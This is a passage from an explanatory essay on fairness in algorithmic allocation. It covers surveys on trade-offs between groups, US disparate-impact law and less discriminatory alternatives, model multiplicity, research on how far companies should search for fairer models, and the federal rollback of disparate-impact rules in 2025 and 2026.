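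The answers also depended on the form of the question. Most respondents in both parties chose the English speakers when asked whether to enrol one Spanish speaker or several English speakers. Many people also chose a plan between the two ends of the trade-off, which does not fit a fixed weight for each Spanish-speaking applicant. The trade-off is a straight line, so anyone with a fixed weight would prefer one end or the other. These people seem to have cared about the overall balance between the groups.

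The survey has other limits. It left out people who support neither party, was only in English, and did not specifically recruit food stamp recipients. Respondents may have given answers they thought the researchers would like. Some may also have favoured English speakers rather than a high total, since a minority still chose the most English speakers even when they cost more to reach. After the study, GetCalFresh changed its ad budget so that the share of Spanish speakers would roughly match their share of people in poverty.

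Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 people about the rides to court in a smaller poll, and only 19% chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail. An equal split was the most popular choice, but many respondents wanted Black residents to get more than half of the rides, even though the next such plan would keep 620 people out of jail instead of 730. Opinions varied so much that a programme adopting the average answer would still leave many people dissatisfied.

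### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes how a case proceeds. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group, for example because a lender's model approves fewer Black applicants. The lender can then defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The lender can still lose if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative, which would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

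This final step resembles the argument from equal totals, but courts and regulators disagree about how effective the alternative has to be. Some courts have required it to be equally effective. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rejected that standard for housing in 2013. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) identified alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue. So the law has sometimes called for a business to accept a small loss, which a strict tie-breaker would never require.

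The law also usually measures disparity by comparing selection rates, which amounts to testing for allocation parity. Such a test can miss serious unfairness, as it would have with the algorithm that chose patients for extra care.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Designers can often train several models that are equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals. This is called model multiplicity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of each would repay. One model approves 80 men, including all 60 who would repay, and 40 women, all of whom would repay. Another, equally accurate, approves 60 men and 60 women, including 50 of each who would repay.

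| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Loans repaid | Defaults | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 80% |

The lender does equally well with either model, but the second removes the gap. This is possible because both models make mistakes, and different models spread their mistakes differently between the sexes. In frontier terms, the second model dominates the first. If a model already makes the best possible use of the data, the gap can be reduced without losing performance only where several strategies tie. Black and colleagues argue that few real models are that good, so an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists.

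Black and colleagues cite Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs and varied the training settings. They report that this relatively limited search found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance. But the monitor expressed performance as a range because of statistical uncertainty, so the results do not prove that these models performed as well as the original.

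### Who has to search, and for how long

Black and colleagues argue that companies should be responsible for finding less discriminatory alternatives to their models, because plaintiffs rarely have the data, money or technical skill. Developers already train and compare many versions of a model to make it more accurate, and could compare disparities at the same time. Under this proposal, a company could not defend a model as necessary unless it had made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one.

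The proposal revives an older rule. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, soon after the Supreme Court created the doctrine in 1971, a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described finding an alternative as the plaintiff's task, and in 1989 it made that task harder. Two years later, Congress restored the law on alternatives as it stood the day before the 1989 decision. But that earlier law was unclear, which leaves room for Black and colleagues' reading.

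*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows why past data alone cannot identify a valid alternative. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly those people in the lender's original data who repaid, along with everyone who applied later. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the original data and have no gap between groups among later applicants, but it would be useless for deciding which new applicants to approve. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative should count only if people can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate, and significantly less discriminatory, on new cases.

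They also examine two defences that companies might offer. One is that closing the gap in approval rates must reduce accuracy. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other would repay a loan. A perfectly accurate lender would approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it refused a third of the applicants in the first group who would repay, it would approve 40% of each group and still be right about 90% of all applicants. So for any model that is right 90% of the time or less, an equally accurate set of decisions with no gap exists in theory. This disproves the claim that no alternative could exist, but making those decisions may require knowing in advance who will repay, so perhaps no real model could match them.

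The other defence is that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. But a company with full information about the population could efficiently find a model that comes very close. If the law ignored tiny improvements, the difficulty of finding the very best model would not matter much.

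In the experiments, the method was to retrain a model up to 100 times and pick the version with the smallest gap on a separate set of data. On US census data, this reduced the gap for one type of model by about one percentage point and slightly improved performance. For another type, the gap fell by 1.7 points but performance worsened. On a small German credit dataset with little initial disparity, the method made no reliable difference.

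The version they picked often did not have the smallest gap on new data. For the type of model that improved on both measures, the version they picked had the smallest gap only 37% of the time. A company searching in good faith can therefore reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for this, whereas Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model could be evidence against the company.

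*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when to stop retraining. A company first decides how large an expected improvement would justify the expense of training another model. After training each model, it calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from the next one and stops when that limit falls below the threshold.

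The limit multiplies the most that a better model could improve on the best gap so far by an upper bound on the chance that the next model is better. Without further assumptions, the most the gap could improve is its full size, because it cannot fall below zero. If the company accepts a 5% risk of error, the bound on the chance after $t$ models is

$$1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{0.05} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}.$$

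Suppose the best gap so far is ten percentage points. After 101 models the bound is 7.3%, so the expected improvement from one more model is at most 0.73 points. After 1,001 models it is at most about 0.1 points.

In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the actual gains shrank much faster. After about 60 models, each new one added only hundredths of a percent, and in several tests the gains were extremely small after fewer than ten. Unless a company can justify stronger assumptions, it may therefore have to train many more models to prove it has searched enough than to find a good one.

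The rule covers only repeated use of one training procedure, chosen in advance. A health system could retrain a cost-prediction model a thousand times and satisfy the rule without discovering that a model that predicts illness would serve patients better. Hays and colleagues present the rule as one part of a wider search.

### The doctrine after the federal changes of 2025 and 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine but has not abolished it. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes the order's position that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". How much of the doctrine remains depends on whether it rests on a statute, court decisions or agency rules.

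In employment, Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on the doctrine in 2025, but workers can still sue. In housing, HUD proposed in January 2026 to rescind its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

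The law is less certain in lending. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a CFPB rule in force since July 21, 2026 expressly removes disparate impact from the regulations on equal access to credit. The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, some of which lenders had used to address racial disparities openly. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the law. In May, fair housing groups sued over the changes. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed another suit on October 29.

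The changes matter most for public programmes. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many hospitals, schools and local agencies. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI over unintentional disparities, so enforcement has depended on federal agencies. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department did the same in July, and its change took effect immediately, without public comment (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate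 impact rule*, 2026).

State law can still apply. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). They said they would continue to enforce these protections, so organisations in those states still have a legal reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives.
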